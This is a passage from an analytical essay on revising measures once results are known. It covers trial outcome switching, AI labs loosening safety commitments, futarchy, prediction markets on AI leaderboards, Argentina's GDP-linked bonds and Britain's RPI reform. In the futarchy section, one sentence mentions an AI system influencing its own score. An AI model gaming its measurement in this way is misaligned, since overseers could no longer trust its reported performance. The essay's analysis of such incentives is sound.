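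Not all of these changes were self-serving. A companion paper, also called *COMPare*, by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), analyses replies from 20 trial teams. One team had planned to report how long patients stayed in hospital, but instead reported length of stay for survivors and days until death for the others. A treatment that kills patients sooner also shortens their stay, so the new outcomes were probably better than the old one. The team's mistake was failing to mention the change in its paper. Other teams argued that readers should simply trust them.

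The COMPare team did not judge motives, but it cites a 2015 review in which eight studies examined whether switching outcomes affected the statistical significance of the published results. Those studies found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because they often could not see the outcomes that researchers had left out. The COMPare team also added two outcomes to its own study after it was under way, and said so in the paper.

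### Bonus targets and safety commitments

Company boards face a similar choice when an executive's bonus target becomes unreachable halfway through the year. When the pandemic closed shops and grounded aircraft in 2020, some American boards lowered or replaced targets they had set months before. They could fairly say that the executives had not caused the closures. But if a board lowers the target after bad luck and doesn't raise it after good luck, it favours the executive. Shareholders would need to know what the same board did in good years to judge whether it was being fair.

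AI developers have begun to revise commitments about their own conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, which gave outsiders a fairly clear test of whether the company kept its word. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

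Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which had not emerged, according to Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

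A commitment meant to bind a company against its own later wishes has little value unless it holds when keeping it becomes difficult. The argument about competitors may be right, but competition was the most predictable difficulty in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

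Anthropic behaved better than Oklahoma's education department in one important respect, because it announced and explained the change. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for regular risk reports and external review. However, the framework is voluntary, so no regulator had to agree to the change. Anthropic's public list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which removed the pause. Readers most needed a comparison for that revision, though the company may have rewritten so much of the text that one would have been hard to read.

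OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment. Both companies made their own standards depend partly on what their competitors do. Neither had announced that it was about to miss its old standard, so neither change is clearly a case of redefining a standard to avoid failing it. But each company loosened a constraint on itself and judged for itself whether its reasons were good enough.

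### When self-serving revision is likely

People can most easily revise a measure in their favour once the results are available. Oklahoma approved its pass marks after students had taken the tests, and researchers who switch outcomes late can choose among results they have seen. Under No Child Left Behind, a state that introduced a new test had to guess how its students would do, which may be one reason the revisions went in both directions.

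Requiring outside approval helps less than one might expect. Oklahoma's commission approved the lower marks, and the journals accepted papers that broke guidelines the journals themselves had endorsed. Approvers can easily miss a problem if they see only what the proposer chooses to show them. The commission changed its mind after the press made the effect of the lower marks obvious.

A duty to report the result under the old definition would make it much harder to present a bad revision as an improvement, though it would not prevent the revision. In 1986 British officials adopted a new unemployment rate with a larger denominator, which lowered the rate by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, according to a table from Radical Statistics. They kept publishing the rate on the old basis too, so readers could see how much of the difference came from the new definition. An independent measure such as NAEP,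 the US national school assessment, provides a check even when the reviser reports nothing.

These cases can't show how often people abuse the power to revise, since most are well known because the revisions looked suspicious. The mapping studies and COMPare are better evidence because they were designed to cover every case in a defined group. The mapping studies found a modest bias, and COMPare found widespread undisclosed changes.

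AI developers work under most of the same conditions. They see the results before they revise the measure, they approve their own revisions, and they can usually publish only the new figure. They can also test alternatives much faster than a trial team can. A developer could score the same stored answers under fifty candidate definitions in an afternoon. If each definition had an independent 5% chance of making a useless update look like an improvement, the chance that at least one would do so would be 92%. In practice the definitions would overlap heavily, so the real chance would be lower, but the developer would have the same temptation to choose a favourable one.

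Revising a measure is weaker evidence of bad faith in AI development than in school testing, because models change every few months and even an honest developer has to revise its measures often.

An old measure is also much easier to keep using for AI systems. Britain's statisticians could not rerun the benefit system of 1979, but a developer can save an old test and its scoring rules and run them on a new model. OpenAI already scores older models against newer policies. Scoring new models against the old policies as well would usually take little extra work, and it would show how much of a reported improvement came from the model and how much from the change in definition.

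## How can redefinition exploit predictions already made?

Oklahoma's lower pass marks made one year's results look better, but a revision can do more harm when people have already acted on a forecast of the measure. It can determine who wins a bet or collects a bonus, and the expectation of a revision can change which plan an organisation adopts. The clearest published model of this problem is futarchy, a form of government in which policies depend on bets about a measure that politicians can later rewrite. The economist Robin Hanson set it out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), which appeared as an article in 2013.

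### How futarchy works

Hanson wants voters to decide what a country should aim for, and people with money at stake to decide how to get there. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. It could start as little more than GDP, the value of what the country produces, and legislators could add lifespan, leisure or happiness. Betting markets then choose the policies:

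1. The legislature defines welfare, $W$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A bank takes one dollar and issues two assets, one paying $W$ dollars and the other paying $1 - W$ dollars. Together they always pay one dollar, so the bank takes no risk.
3. Somebody proposes a policy, $N$. Traders buy and sell the first asset on condition that $N$ becomes law. If it doesn't, the market cancels their trades and everyone keeps what they had. A trader who pays 62 cents therefore expects welfare to average at least 0.62 if $N$ becomes law.
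4. In a parallel market, traders bet on welfare if the status quo, $Q$, continues.
5. If the first price is clearly higher than the second, $N$ becomes law.
6. Government agencies later measure $W$, and the assets pay out.

The rule for adopting a policy is therefore

$$E[W \mid N] > E[W \mid Q],$$

where $E[W \mid N]$ is the average welfare that traders expect if $N$ becomes law. More detailed rules would say how large and lasting a price difference has to be before it counts as clear.

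A long time can pass between adopting a policy and measuring its result. Hanson suggests a trial in which prediction markets set interest rates, using a measure that sums economic growth minus unemployment and inflation over the next forty quarters, or ten years. A ten-year bet on British unemployment made at the start of 1980 would have run through seven of the nine changes that government statisticians later accepted had distorted the figures.

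### Three abuses

Someone who controls the measure can redefine it to make an earlier forecast come true. Suppose a manager at the invented hospital predicts a four-hour score of 90% by June, and in June the score is 84%. If she then starts the clock at the nurse's assessment, the score becomes 91% and anyone who bet against her loses. A bonus or a public promise gives her the same reason to redefine the measure as a bet of her own would.

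A colleague who only hears about the change before it is announced can bet on it, much like an insider trading shares. This can happen even when the new definition is better and the people who wrote it are honest. The colleague profits from knowing what the hospital will count, without knowing anything about how well it will treat patients.

An organisation can also adopt a policy that scores well only because it alters the measurement. The hospital might buy record-keeping software that logs a patient as treated when a nurse hands over a painkiller. Nobody has to rewrite the definition, and the traders don't have to be dishonest, because their bets pay according to the published figure. Hanson concedes that traders would approve such a policy. If measured welfare is true welfare $V$ plus an error $\epsilon$, the advantage that traders see in $N$ is

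$$\big(E[V \mid N] - E[V \mid Q]\big) + \big(E[\epsilon \mid N] - E[\epsilon \mid Q]\big).$$

The first bracket is the real improvement, and the second is the change in the error. A trader has no reason to prefer either. An AI system that can influence its own score creates a similar problem.

### A rumour at the hospital

Suppose the hospital uses conditional bets to choose between two plans. Plan A keeps patients in their ambulances until a nurse is free to assess them, then moves them through quickly. Plan B pays for an extra doctor in the evenings. Each asset pays one dollar for every percentage point of the hospital's score. Staff have heard a rumour that the clock will soon start at the nurse's assessment, which would favour Plan A because its long waits come before that point.

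| | Forecast under the present measure | Forecast under the rumoured measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 86 | 93 |
| Plan B | 88 | 89 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the hospital adopts the new measure before settlement, and suppose that it doesn't depend on which plan the hospital chooses. If settlement uses whichever version is then in force, traders will value Plan A at $86(1-q) + 93q = 86 + 7q$ and Plan B at $88(1-q) + 89q = 88 + q$. Plan A overtakes Plan B when

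$$86 + 7q > 88 + q, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A rumour that traders think has a 40% chance of being true is therefore enough to make the hospital choose Plan A, which is worse by its current measure. The hospital would still have Plan A even if it never changed the measure.

The threshold is lower if managers would change the measure only to vindicate Plan A. Plan B's value then stays at 88, and Plan A has the higher expected value once the chance of redefinition exceeds two in seven, or about 29%.

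Advance knowledge of a redefinition can also change the decision. If traders put the chance of redefinition at 20%, Plan A trades at 87.40 dollars and Plan B at 88.20, so the hospital is about to choose Plan B. If it does, the market will cancel all trades in Plan A, and a manager who knows that the change is certain can't profit from them. She has a reason to keep buying Plan A until its price passes Plan B's. If she succeeds, the hospital adopts Plan A, and she receives 93 dollars for each asset she bought for less than 89.

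Settling each bet under the definition in force when the traders made it removes this opportunity. Plan A is then worth 86 and Plan B is worth 88, whatever the value of $q$. Plan B stays ahead, and the manager cannot profit from the secret in this market.

The hospital can still adopt the new measure and then open a new market, in which Plan A leads by 93 to 89. But it would have to approve the new definition openly before anyone could use it to choose a plan, and patients waiting in ambulances could object then. If the new measure were an improvement, this requirement would cause a delay or a poor decision in the meantime.

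Settling predictions under the old definition also doesn't stop a plan from altering the measurement. The record-keeping software still raises the score, as long as the old definition lets whoever keeps the records decide what "treated" means.

### Who may change the welfare measure

Hanson's detailed proposal has a separate rule for each of these problems. The legislature may revise the definition of welfare, but the agencies must eventually publish values for every past official definition on which bets for that year remain open. Those bets are therefore settled under the old definition. The rule also makes redefinition a poor way to make a failed forecast look correct, because the old figure would appear next to the new one.

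The agencies should be independent enough that changes in other institutions don't substantially and systematically change the figures they report. Hanson also suggests that several agencies collect similar data, with the median of their estimates as the official figure. If three auditors put the hospital's score at 84, 85 and 91, the official score would be 85, and someone who had corrupted one auditor to inflate it would have to corrupt a second. But using the median wouldn't help if all three relied on the same software.

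Hanson would not let markets approve a policy that would "substantially and systematically influence how welfare is defined or measured", and is also wary of letting them change the political process through which legislators revise the definition. If a proposal combines a policy with a change to the measure, as a treaty might if each country promised to give weight to the other's welfare, Hanson would have traders judge the policy and elected representatives vote on the change. Similarly, the hospital could let traders judge whether new software would save doctors' time, but would need a separate decision to let the software change what counts as treatment.

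Legislators could also abuse their power by writing a policy into the measure. If they wanted a certain road, they could add a term that becomes large once the road exists. Traders would then have to agree that building it raises welfare. Hanson would have courts strike down a redefinition if it "seemed too directly an attempt to implement specific policy" and that policy was justified by other measurable outcomes. For instance, a road is useful because it shortens journeys, so the measure could count shorter journeys instead.

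That test would catch a rule that gave the hospital ten extra points for adopting Plan A, but it probably wouldn't catch the move to the nurse's assessment, which mentions neither plan and has a plausible administrative reason. The courts also couldn't ban every term that refers to an action, because Hanson allows the measure to count some actions, such as violations of basic rights, as good or bad in themselves. Hanson accepts that the public may have to treat rigged definitions as a scandal, and argues that at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy.

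Hanson thinks people are unlikely to bias a decision by corrupting the measurement. Anyone who tried would have to commit to changing the figure only if the decision went one way, and would also need either a lot of money or a way to convince wealthy traders without alerting the authorities. This argument is reasonable for points secretly added to a score, but much weaker for a change of definition, because the same new definition can help one policy more than another. The rumoured clock at the hospital applies equally to both plans, but it adds seven points to Plan A and only one to Plan B. A manager with the authority to change the definition also doesn't need to hide the change from the authorities.

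### A market that looks ahead

If every decision is settled under the present definition, traders will approve policies that exploit any mistake in that definition until the legislature fixes it. Hanson therefore adds a second market, where traders bet on welfare as the legislature will define it after a delay, such as a year. If this market clearly predicts that a policy will lower welfare under the later definition, it vetoes the policy.

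At the hospital, this would let a rumour of redefinition block a change but not force one through. Suppose Plan A is the current practice and someone proposes Plan B. Plan B wins under the present measure, by 88 to 86, but the second market vetoes it if the chance of redefinition is clearly above one third. If Plan B is the current practice instead, Plan A is rejected however strong the rumour is, because it loses under the present measure.

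A manager who likes the current practice could therefore protect it by hinting that a new definition is coming. Hanson acknowledges that the veto may give more power to representatives with private information about future definitions, but thinks this may be worth accepting to avoid decisions based on a faulty measure. That seems right when a bad decision would be hard to reverse, but it is harder to defend when the current practice is doing harm.

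The economist Tyler Cowen has argued against futarchy that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily. The hospital's clock supports his objection. Someone might want to start it at the nurse's assessment because they believe patients are safe once they reach the hospital, which is a medical claim, or because they think waiting in an ambulance matters less, which is a value judgement. If the change goes to a vote, voters will decide a medical question that traders were supposed to answer, but if traders decide it, they will be choosing the standard that determines whether they win their own bets.

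### What old definitions cost

In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson points out that each bet creates assets tied to the measure in force at the time. These assets last until someone has measured everything they refer to, so frequent revisions leave many kinds of asset in circulation at once. Hanson gives this as a reason to limit how often the measure changes.

The burden could be considerable. If bets at the hospital ran for two years and managers revised the measure every three months, traders would hold assets tied to eight or nine definitions. Fewer people would trade each asset, and the hospital would have to keep calculating scores it no longer used for anything else. The old scores would be easier to calculate for AI systems, because saved tests can be rerun, but the number of versions could still grow quickly. Bets on compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, for example,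 would have involved six versions if they had spanned its five recent revisions.

Hanson's initial measure of national welfare would make matters worse, because it averages welfare over all future years, with later years counting for less. Agencies would have to apply every definition ever used, every year, indefinitely. One shortcut that Hanson suggests is to count the next twenty years directly and then add a term for welfare as the government of that time defines it. But this leaves part of every bet open to redefinition. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the years after the twentieth carry

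$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

of the total weight. More than half the value of a bet would then depend on a definition that nobody had written yet.

Different measures would be vulnerable in different ways. Hanson also considers making citizenship tradeable and measuring a nation by the market value of its citizenships, land and other assets. Legislators would have little to redefine, but they would have adopted a very particular idea of national success. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed that citizens rate how well their lives have gone each year on a scale from 0 to 1. Officials would struggle to rewrite that definition, although a campaign that persuaded people to give higher ratings would have much the same effect as rewriting it.

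Even if the definition stays fixed for existing bets, the data needed to settle them may disappear. Once the hospital starts its clock at the nurse's assessment, it may stop recording ambulance arrival times. It could then refund the old bets, use the last known score or ask someone to estimate the missing one. Each option rewards someone for letting the records lapse. Refunds, for instance, would benefit everyone who expected to lose.

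People may also keep working toward a measure they know is bad. A manager whose bonus depends on the old four-hour score has a reason to keep sending doctors to the patient with the sprained wrist until the bonus is settled. The hospital could switch its scheduling system to a better measure immediately and calculate the old score only to pay out bets and bonuses. But forecasters assumed that staff would still be trying to raise the old score. If staff stop trying, both plans may score lower than anyone predicted, and one may fall further than the other. Changes in how people behave under the new definition can therefore still affect bets settled under the old one.

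### When real markets depend on a changing measure

Hanson's *Futarchy* describes futarchy as an untried form of government, but smaller organisations have tested parts of it. In 2025 Optimism, which supports a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, let forecasters choose five projects to receive 100,000 of its OP tokens each. The forecasters used play money to predict how much each project would increase its "total value locked", the value of the crypto assets deposited in it. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

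Rocket Pool was the forecasters' favourite. They predicted that its deposits on the Superchain would rise by $59 million, but its score stayed at zero. The published definition counted deposits in Rocket Pool itself, while the project was trying to increase the use of its token across the Superchain. The organisers could have made the forecast partly correct by changing the definition to count the token wherever people had deposited it. Instead, Optimism reported the zero and acknowledged that there had been confusion. Across the five chosen projects, forecasters had predicted a rise of about $239 million, roughly $200 million too much.

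Another weakness of the measure was that forecasters predicted how much each project would grow with a grant, rather than how much growth the grant would add. A project that was already growing quickly could therefore win even if the grant made no difference. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later found that projects' earlier trends seemed to explain their growth. After seeing the first trial, the organisers of a planned follow-up at Uniswap, a crypto exchange, changed the prediction question. Changing it between rounds let them learn from the mistake without altering any bets already made.

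Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) describes a correction to previously announced results. A script had read a profit of 790% as 7.9 instead of 790, which gave percentage profits too little weight in the rankings. The organisers recalculated the rewards but kept the announced formula, which weighted percentage profit at 75% and the amount won at 25%. This is consistent with settling predictions under the old version, because forecasters were entitled to the formula they were promised and the correction only fixed an error in applying it.

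Optimism also depended on a measure it didn't control, because its rules took each project's deposits from DefiLlama, a data website. According to CoinDesk (2022), the site once changed its default figures to exclude assets that projects counted twice, after reports that a developer had used double counting to inflate the total for the Solana blockchain. The new default cut some blockchains' totals by billions of dollars, though users could switch back to the old figures. The revision was sensible, and keeping both versions available was better still. But if DefiLlama had made a similar change during the trial, a rule that referred only to the figure "as reported" would not have specified which version applied.

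Bets on AI models raise the same issue. Arena ranks models by asking people to vote on which of two answers they prefer, and betting exchanges use its leaderboard to settle bets on which company has the best model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records frequent changes of method. On 12 May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and said that adding earlier votes of this kind might shift scores slightly. It also corrected for two biases in the new votes, including one towards the answer on the left.

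Arena also changed what its "Steerability" score for AI agents measures. Until 30 September 2026, the score recorded whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it, so models got no credit for avoiding mistakes. The new score covers every turn that Arena can assess, including those the model gets right the first time. Arena explained the change and promised to recalculate past scores under the new method. That would help readers compare models over time, but anyone who had bet on the old score would need Arena to score new sessions by the old method as well.

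Market organisers can reduce this risk by naming the version they will use. Arena can adjust its scores for the length and style of answers. When it first did so, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the terms of a 2025 market that used the leaderboard's "default (style control on)". If Arena had changed its default before settlement, "default" and "style control on" would have referred to different scores. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* avoids this conflict by specifying style control off. Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* uses the rank column instead of the score column, but it is a new market with its own terms, so the change did not affect bets in the April market.

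Even these terms fix only the leaderboard's settings, not Arena's method. Two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, will both check the leaderboard on 31 December to settle their markets for the end of 2026, according to DeFi Rate. A trader who bets in early December risks Arena changing its method before then. Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a change at 11 a.m. could lead them to name different winners. If the leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable, Polymarket will settle on "Other", so anyone holding that bet would gain from the leaderboard's disappearance.

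Even when the wording of a bet is fixed, someone still has to interpret it. Steptoe, a law firm, describes bets on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi, where over $47 million was traded on the question, interpreted its own terms more conservatively. Hanson would let each policy proposal name the person who will interpret it. A bet on a success measure could also name its interpreter, as long as that person has no stake in the answer.

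## What happened when governments changed indices that payments depended on?

Governments also make promises that depend on a measure they can later revise. A bond or pension linked to an official index may run for thirty years, and the index will almost certainly change before it ends. To handle such changes, Argentina put a formula in its bonds and Britain gave a minister a temporary veto. Statisticians had good reasons for wanting the revisions in both countries, but people who had relied on the old figures stood to lose a lot of money.

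### Argentina's growth-linked securities

Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001, and in 2005 it offered its creditors new bonds worth far less than the old ones. Some creditors thought the government's growth forecasts were too gloomy. To win them over, it added securities that would pay out if the economy did better than forecast. Lord Justice Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, sets out the terms. The securities include a table of "base case" GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034, in 1993 prices. Argentina owes a payment for a given year only if it meets three conditions:

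1. GDP is higher than the base case for that year.
2. GDP has grown faster since the previous year than the base case has.
3. The payment would not take the total above 48% of the securities' face value.

Holders then share 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeds the base case, measured in current prices.

To compare output between years, statisticians can value it all at the prices of a single base year, so that inflation doesn't look like growth. As the economy changes, the base year goes out of date. Methods designed for Argentina's economy in 1993 were of little use for measuring mobile phones or online shopping. Statisticians therefore rebase the series, which means choosing a newer base year and usually changing what they count and how. International guidance recommends rebasing every five to ten years, so buyers of the securities could expect it to happen more than once before the last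 payment.

In March 2014, INDEC, the national statistics office, published its first GDP figures in 2004 prices, beginning with growth for 2013. Apart from inflation, the wider coverage raised measured GDP by about 27%. It also changed growth rates by amounts that varied from year to year. In 2008, the economy grew by 6.76% according to the 1993 series but 3.10% according to the 2004 series. The base case rose by 3.30% that year, so growth exceeded it only in the 1993 series.

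In 2013 the base case rose by 3.22%, and the new series showed growth of 2.93%. The government announced in December 2014 that it owed nothing for 2013. INDEC had published figures in 1993 prices for the first three quarters of 2013 but never published a full-year figure in those prices.

### Two readings of the same clause

The securities had a clause about rebasing. If INDEC "at any time" used a base year other than 1993, the base case for each year would be multiplied by the ratio of that year's actual GDP in the new prices to its actual GDP in 1993 prices.

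Four investors sued Argentina in London, arguing that the clause required a new fraction every year. Let $B_t$ be the base case for year $t$, $O_t$ actual GDP in the old series and $N_t$ actual GDP in the new one. On the investors' reading, the first condition becomes

$$N_t > B_t \times \frac{N_t}{O_t}, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad O_t > B_t.$$

The new series cancels out. It also cancels out of the growth condition, as long as each year's base case is adjusted by that year's own fraction:

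$$\frac{N_t}{N_{t-1}} > \frac{B_t N_t / O_t}{B_{t-1} N_{t-1} / O_{t-1}}, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac{O_t}{O_{t-1}} > \frac{B_t}{B_{t-1}}.$$

The experts on both sides accepted this result. Argentina would meet both conditions in the new prices if and only if it met them in 1993 prices. Rebasing could therefore never create or cancel a payment, but someone would have to keep calculating $O_t$ until the securities expired.

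Argentina argued that the clause called for a single adjustment. The whole table would be multiplied by the fraction for 2012, the last full year with official figures in 1993 prices, and then left unchanged until the next rebasing. Every figure in the table would rise by the same proportion, so the table's growth rates would not change, and growth of 2.93% would still fall short of the table's 3.22%.

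Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring as Argentina's finance secretary, publicly disagreed with the government in 2014. He used the investors' method and calculated that the adjusted base case had grown by only about 1.38% in 2013. If he was working from the 2.93% figure, the old series must have shown growth of about

$$\frac{1.0322 \times 1.0293}{1.0138} - 1 \approx 4.8\%.$$

In April 2023, Mr Justice Picken ruled for the investors in the High Court and ordered Argentina to pay all the holders a total of about €1.3 billion (*Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, 2023). The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the decision in June 2024. That October the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, which left Argentina 45 days to pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024).

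The judges relied mainly on the clause's wording. They read "at any time" as covering every year in which INDEC uses a newer base, not just the year of the switch. They found that "such" year had to mean the year in question, because the clause never mentions 2012 or any other year of overlap. The denominator is also always in 1993 prices, even after a second or third rebasing, whereas Argentina's reading would have required the court to replace 1993 with a later year each time.

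Popplewell accepted that the parties could sensibly have chosen Argentina's version, and that it was better in some respects. Argentina had asked why anybody would want payments in the 2030s to depend on the economy's structure in 1993. It also pointed out that under the investors' reading nobody could calculate a year's target until the year was over, and that the country might have to pay during a recession. Its expert gave an example in which GDP fell by 10% in the new series but grew by 3.3% in the old one. A gap that large is possible, but it is almost four times the largest in the comparisons between series that the court saw, which went back to 1950.

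The investors replied that Argentina's reading would make payments depend on when INDEC happened to introduce the new series. If INDEC had reported all of 2013 in the old prices, as it had begun to do, and switched a year later, Argentina would have owed the payment. English law would have given investors some protection, because it would not let Argentina use its discretion capriciously or for an improper purpose. But a government could still pick the cheaper of two reasonable dates. Popplewell thought this gave investors good reason to prefer an annual adjustment, even if they trusted INDEC's statisticians.

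### Who has to keep the old series going?

The securities did not expressly require Argentina to publish GDP in 1993 prices after it changed the base year, and the experts agreed that no statistical office had ever kept publishing an old series in this way. Argentina argued that the parties could not have intended a formula that depended on figures nobody would produce.

The court reversed this argument. Both sides agreed that Argentina had an unwritten duty to publish whatever data the securities needed, so the judges first decided what data the clause required and then concluded that Argentina had to supply it. They might have decided otherwise if producing the data had been disproportionately difficult or expensive, but it wasn't.

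The idea was less unusual than Argentina claimed. In 2004 the White House Council of Economic Advisers had suggested that governments issuing such bonds could maintain a GDP series calculated by the old method until the bonds matured. This is close to Hanson's rule that agencies should publish values for old definitions while bets on them remain open. Another paper that year recommended ignoring revisions to the data after a certain point. Eduardo Borensztein, who co-wrote it, later appeared as Argentina's expert witness.

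INDEC had not kept the series, so under the court's reading, holders had a right to payments based on figures that did not officially exist. A formula that depends on an old measure is much safer if the contract also specifies who must calculate that measure and what happens if they stop.

### The question of bad faith

The investors also alleged that Argentina had acted in bad faith when it produced the new figures in March 2014. Neither court decided whether this was true. Picken had already ruled for the investors on the wording and thought it undesirable to rule on such a serious allegation against a state.

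The background Picken describes could support either side. In August and September 2013, the economy ministry used projections in 1993 prices to budget for a payment that the rebasing then eliminated. INDEC also had a history of political interference. But the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been pressing Argentina since June 2011 to adopt 2004 prices, because it believed the old series overstated GDP. It formally censured Argentina in February 2013 for failing to correct its statistics, and in December it set a March 2014 deadline for publishing the revised figures. Argentina says it was simply meeting that deadline.

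A statistical office could have published the same numbers whether it was acting honestly or trying to save the government money. The formula protected the investors either way, because they could rely on what the clause meant without having to prove the officials' motives.

Even so, almost ten years passed between the missed payment and the end of the appeals, and the dispute continued after that. Maza reports in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts* (2026) that in June 2026, after a settlement with two other creditors, talks over the London judgment had yet to resume and Argentina faced new claims.

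### Britain's Retail Prices Index

The investors' barrister had cited British government bonds, known as gilts, as evidence that people will knowingly tie themselves to an old measure. Payments on index-linked gilts follow the Retail Prices Index (RPI), even though the government now prefers other measures of inflation. But holders of these gilts have much weaker protection than the Argentine investors, because the gilt contracts don't fix how statisticians must calculate the RPI.

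The RPI has well-known faults and has at times greatly overestimated inflation. The UK Statistics Authority, an independent public body, would probably have phased it out, but section 21 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* requires it to publish the index every month. In March 2019 the Authority proposed to keep the RPI's name but calculate it using the methods and data of CPIH, a newer index of consumer prices that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs.

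Section 21 also sets out who can stop such a change:

1. The Authority must consult the Bank of England before it changes the index's coverage or basic calculation.
2. The Bank judges whether the change is fundamental and would materially harm the holders of certain gilts.
3. If the Bank thinks so, the Authority needs the consent of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister.

Section 21 protects only gilts issued before April 2008 with terms on early repayment if the index changed. Three of these were still in circulation when consultation on the reform began in March 2020, and the last matures in 2030. According to HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020), the Chancellor refused in September 2019 to allow the change before February 2025, and his successor refused in October 2020 to allow it before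 the last protected gilt matured. The Authority then asked the Bank about making the change in February 2030. The Bank replied that from 2030 the reform should not materially harm holders of the protected gilts, so the Authority would no longer need the Chancellor's consent.

The Chancellor could therefore delay the reform by more than a decade but could not stop it. The reform will reduce what the Treasury pays on its debts, so by using his veto he favoured the government's creditors over the Treasury. The Act did not guarantee that a Chancellor short of money would do the same.

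### How chain linking works

The Authority will join the two indices by chain linking. It will take the last value of the old RPI and apply the growth of the new series to it from then on:

$$\text{RPI}^*_t = \text{RPI}_{\text{link}} \times \frac{A_t}{A_{\text{link}}},$$

where $A$ is an index built with CPIH methods and "link" is the last month before the change. HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority illustrate this with figures from 2017. The RPI stood at 265.5 in January, and prices measured by CPIH methods rose by 0.6% in February. The reformed RPI for February would have been 265.5 × 1.006, or 267.1. There is no sudden jump, and nobody loses the increases they have already received.

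The annual rate takes a year to fully reflect a change in method. In February 2017 it would have been 2.7% for the reformed RPI and 2.3% for CPIH, because the RPI calculation would still have compared a value from the new method with a 2016 value from the old one. By February 2018 both rates would have been 2.4%.

Chain linking preserves past increases in an index, but a change of method can still reduce future ones. Suppose the old RPI would have risen by 3% a year and the new one rises by 2%. After ten years, a pension of £1,000 a month will have reached £1,219 instead of £1,344. The loss may be easier to impose because the monthly payment never falls.

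The single adjustment that Argentina proposed is a form of chain linking too. If the fraction for 2012 is applied to every later year, the level condition becomes

$$O_{2012} \times \frac{N_t}{N_{2012}} > B_t.$$

Splicing extends the last value of the old series with the growth of the new one, as the UK Statistics Authority plans to do with the RPI. Statisticians around the world use it as a standard way to make a series continuous. The English courts held that the terms of Argentina's securities required a different method, but they found nothing wrong with splicing as statistics.

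### Who pays for a better index?

The consultation received 831 responses, of which 257 came from members of the British Airways pension scheme. Of the 106 respondents who accepted the statistical method as rigorous, 47 added that this was beside the point because they were worried about money.

HM Treasury and the UK Statistics Authority cite a Pensions Policy Institute estimate that reforming the RPI in 2030 would cut lifetime income from an RPI-linked pension by 4% for the average woman aged 65 in 2020 and 5% for the average man of the same age. Women will usually lose more in total, though, because they live longer. Some pension funds hold RPI-linked gilts but owe pensions linked to a different index, so their assets will lose value while their debts do not. People repaying student loans will gain, because their interest rate depends partly on the RPI.

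Many respondents suggested a compromise in which the new RPI would equal CPIH plus a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, to make up for the average difference. Banks had recently done something similar when they replaced LIBOR, a discredited benchmark for interest rates. They added the median difference between the two rates over five years to the new rate, so that the switch would not transfer wealth from one side of a contract to the other. The Authority rejected the comparison because LIBOR was a benchmark for financial transactions, whereas the RPI is supposed to measure inflation and would be wrong if a fixed amount were added to it.

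That is a fair statistical argument, but nobody was responsible for considering the effect on pensioners. The law required the Authority to decide on statistical grounds and let the Chancellor consider only a narrow set of effects, including those on gilts and the public finances but not those on private pensions. The government could have compensated people separately and left the index alone. It refused to compensate even gilt holders, arguing that their contracts promised the RPI and they would still get it.

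The trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer pension schemes challenged the reform in the High Court, which dismissed their claim in September 2022. Parliament had not amended section 21 by August 2026, so the veto is still due to lose its force in time for the planned change in February 2030.

The Authority changed only the method, since it still wants the RPI to measure consumer inflation. Yet the change will move a great deal of money. An expert body may be the right body to choose the method, but someone else needs the power to deal with the consequences.

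### When nobody can compute the measure

OpenAI and Microsoft had a harder problem, because part of their partnership depended on a measure with no official series. Some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, even though OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it.

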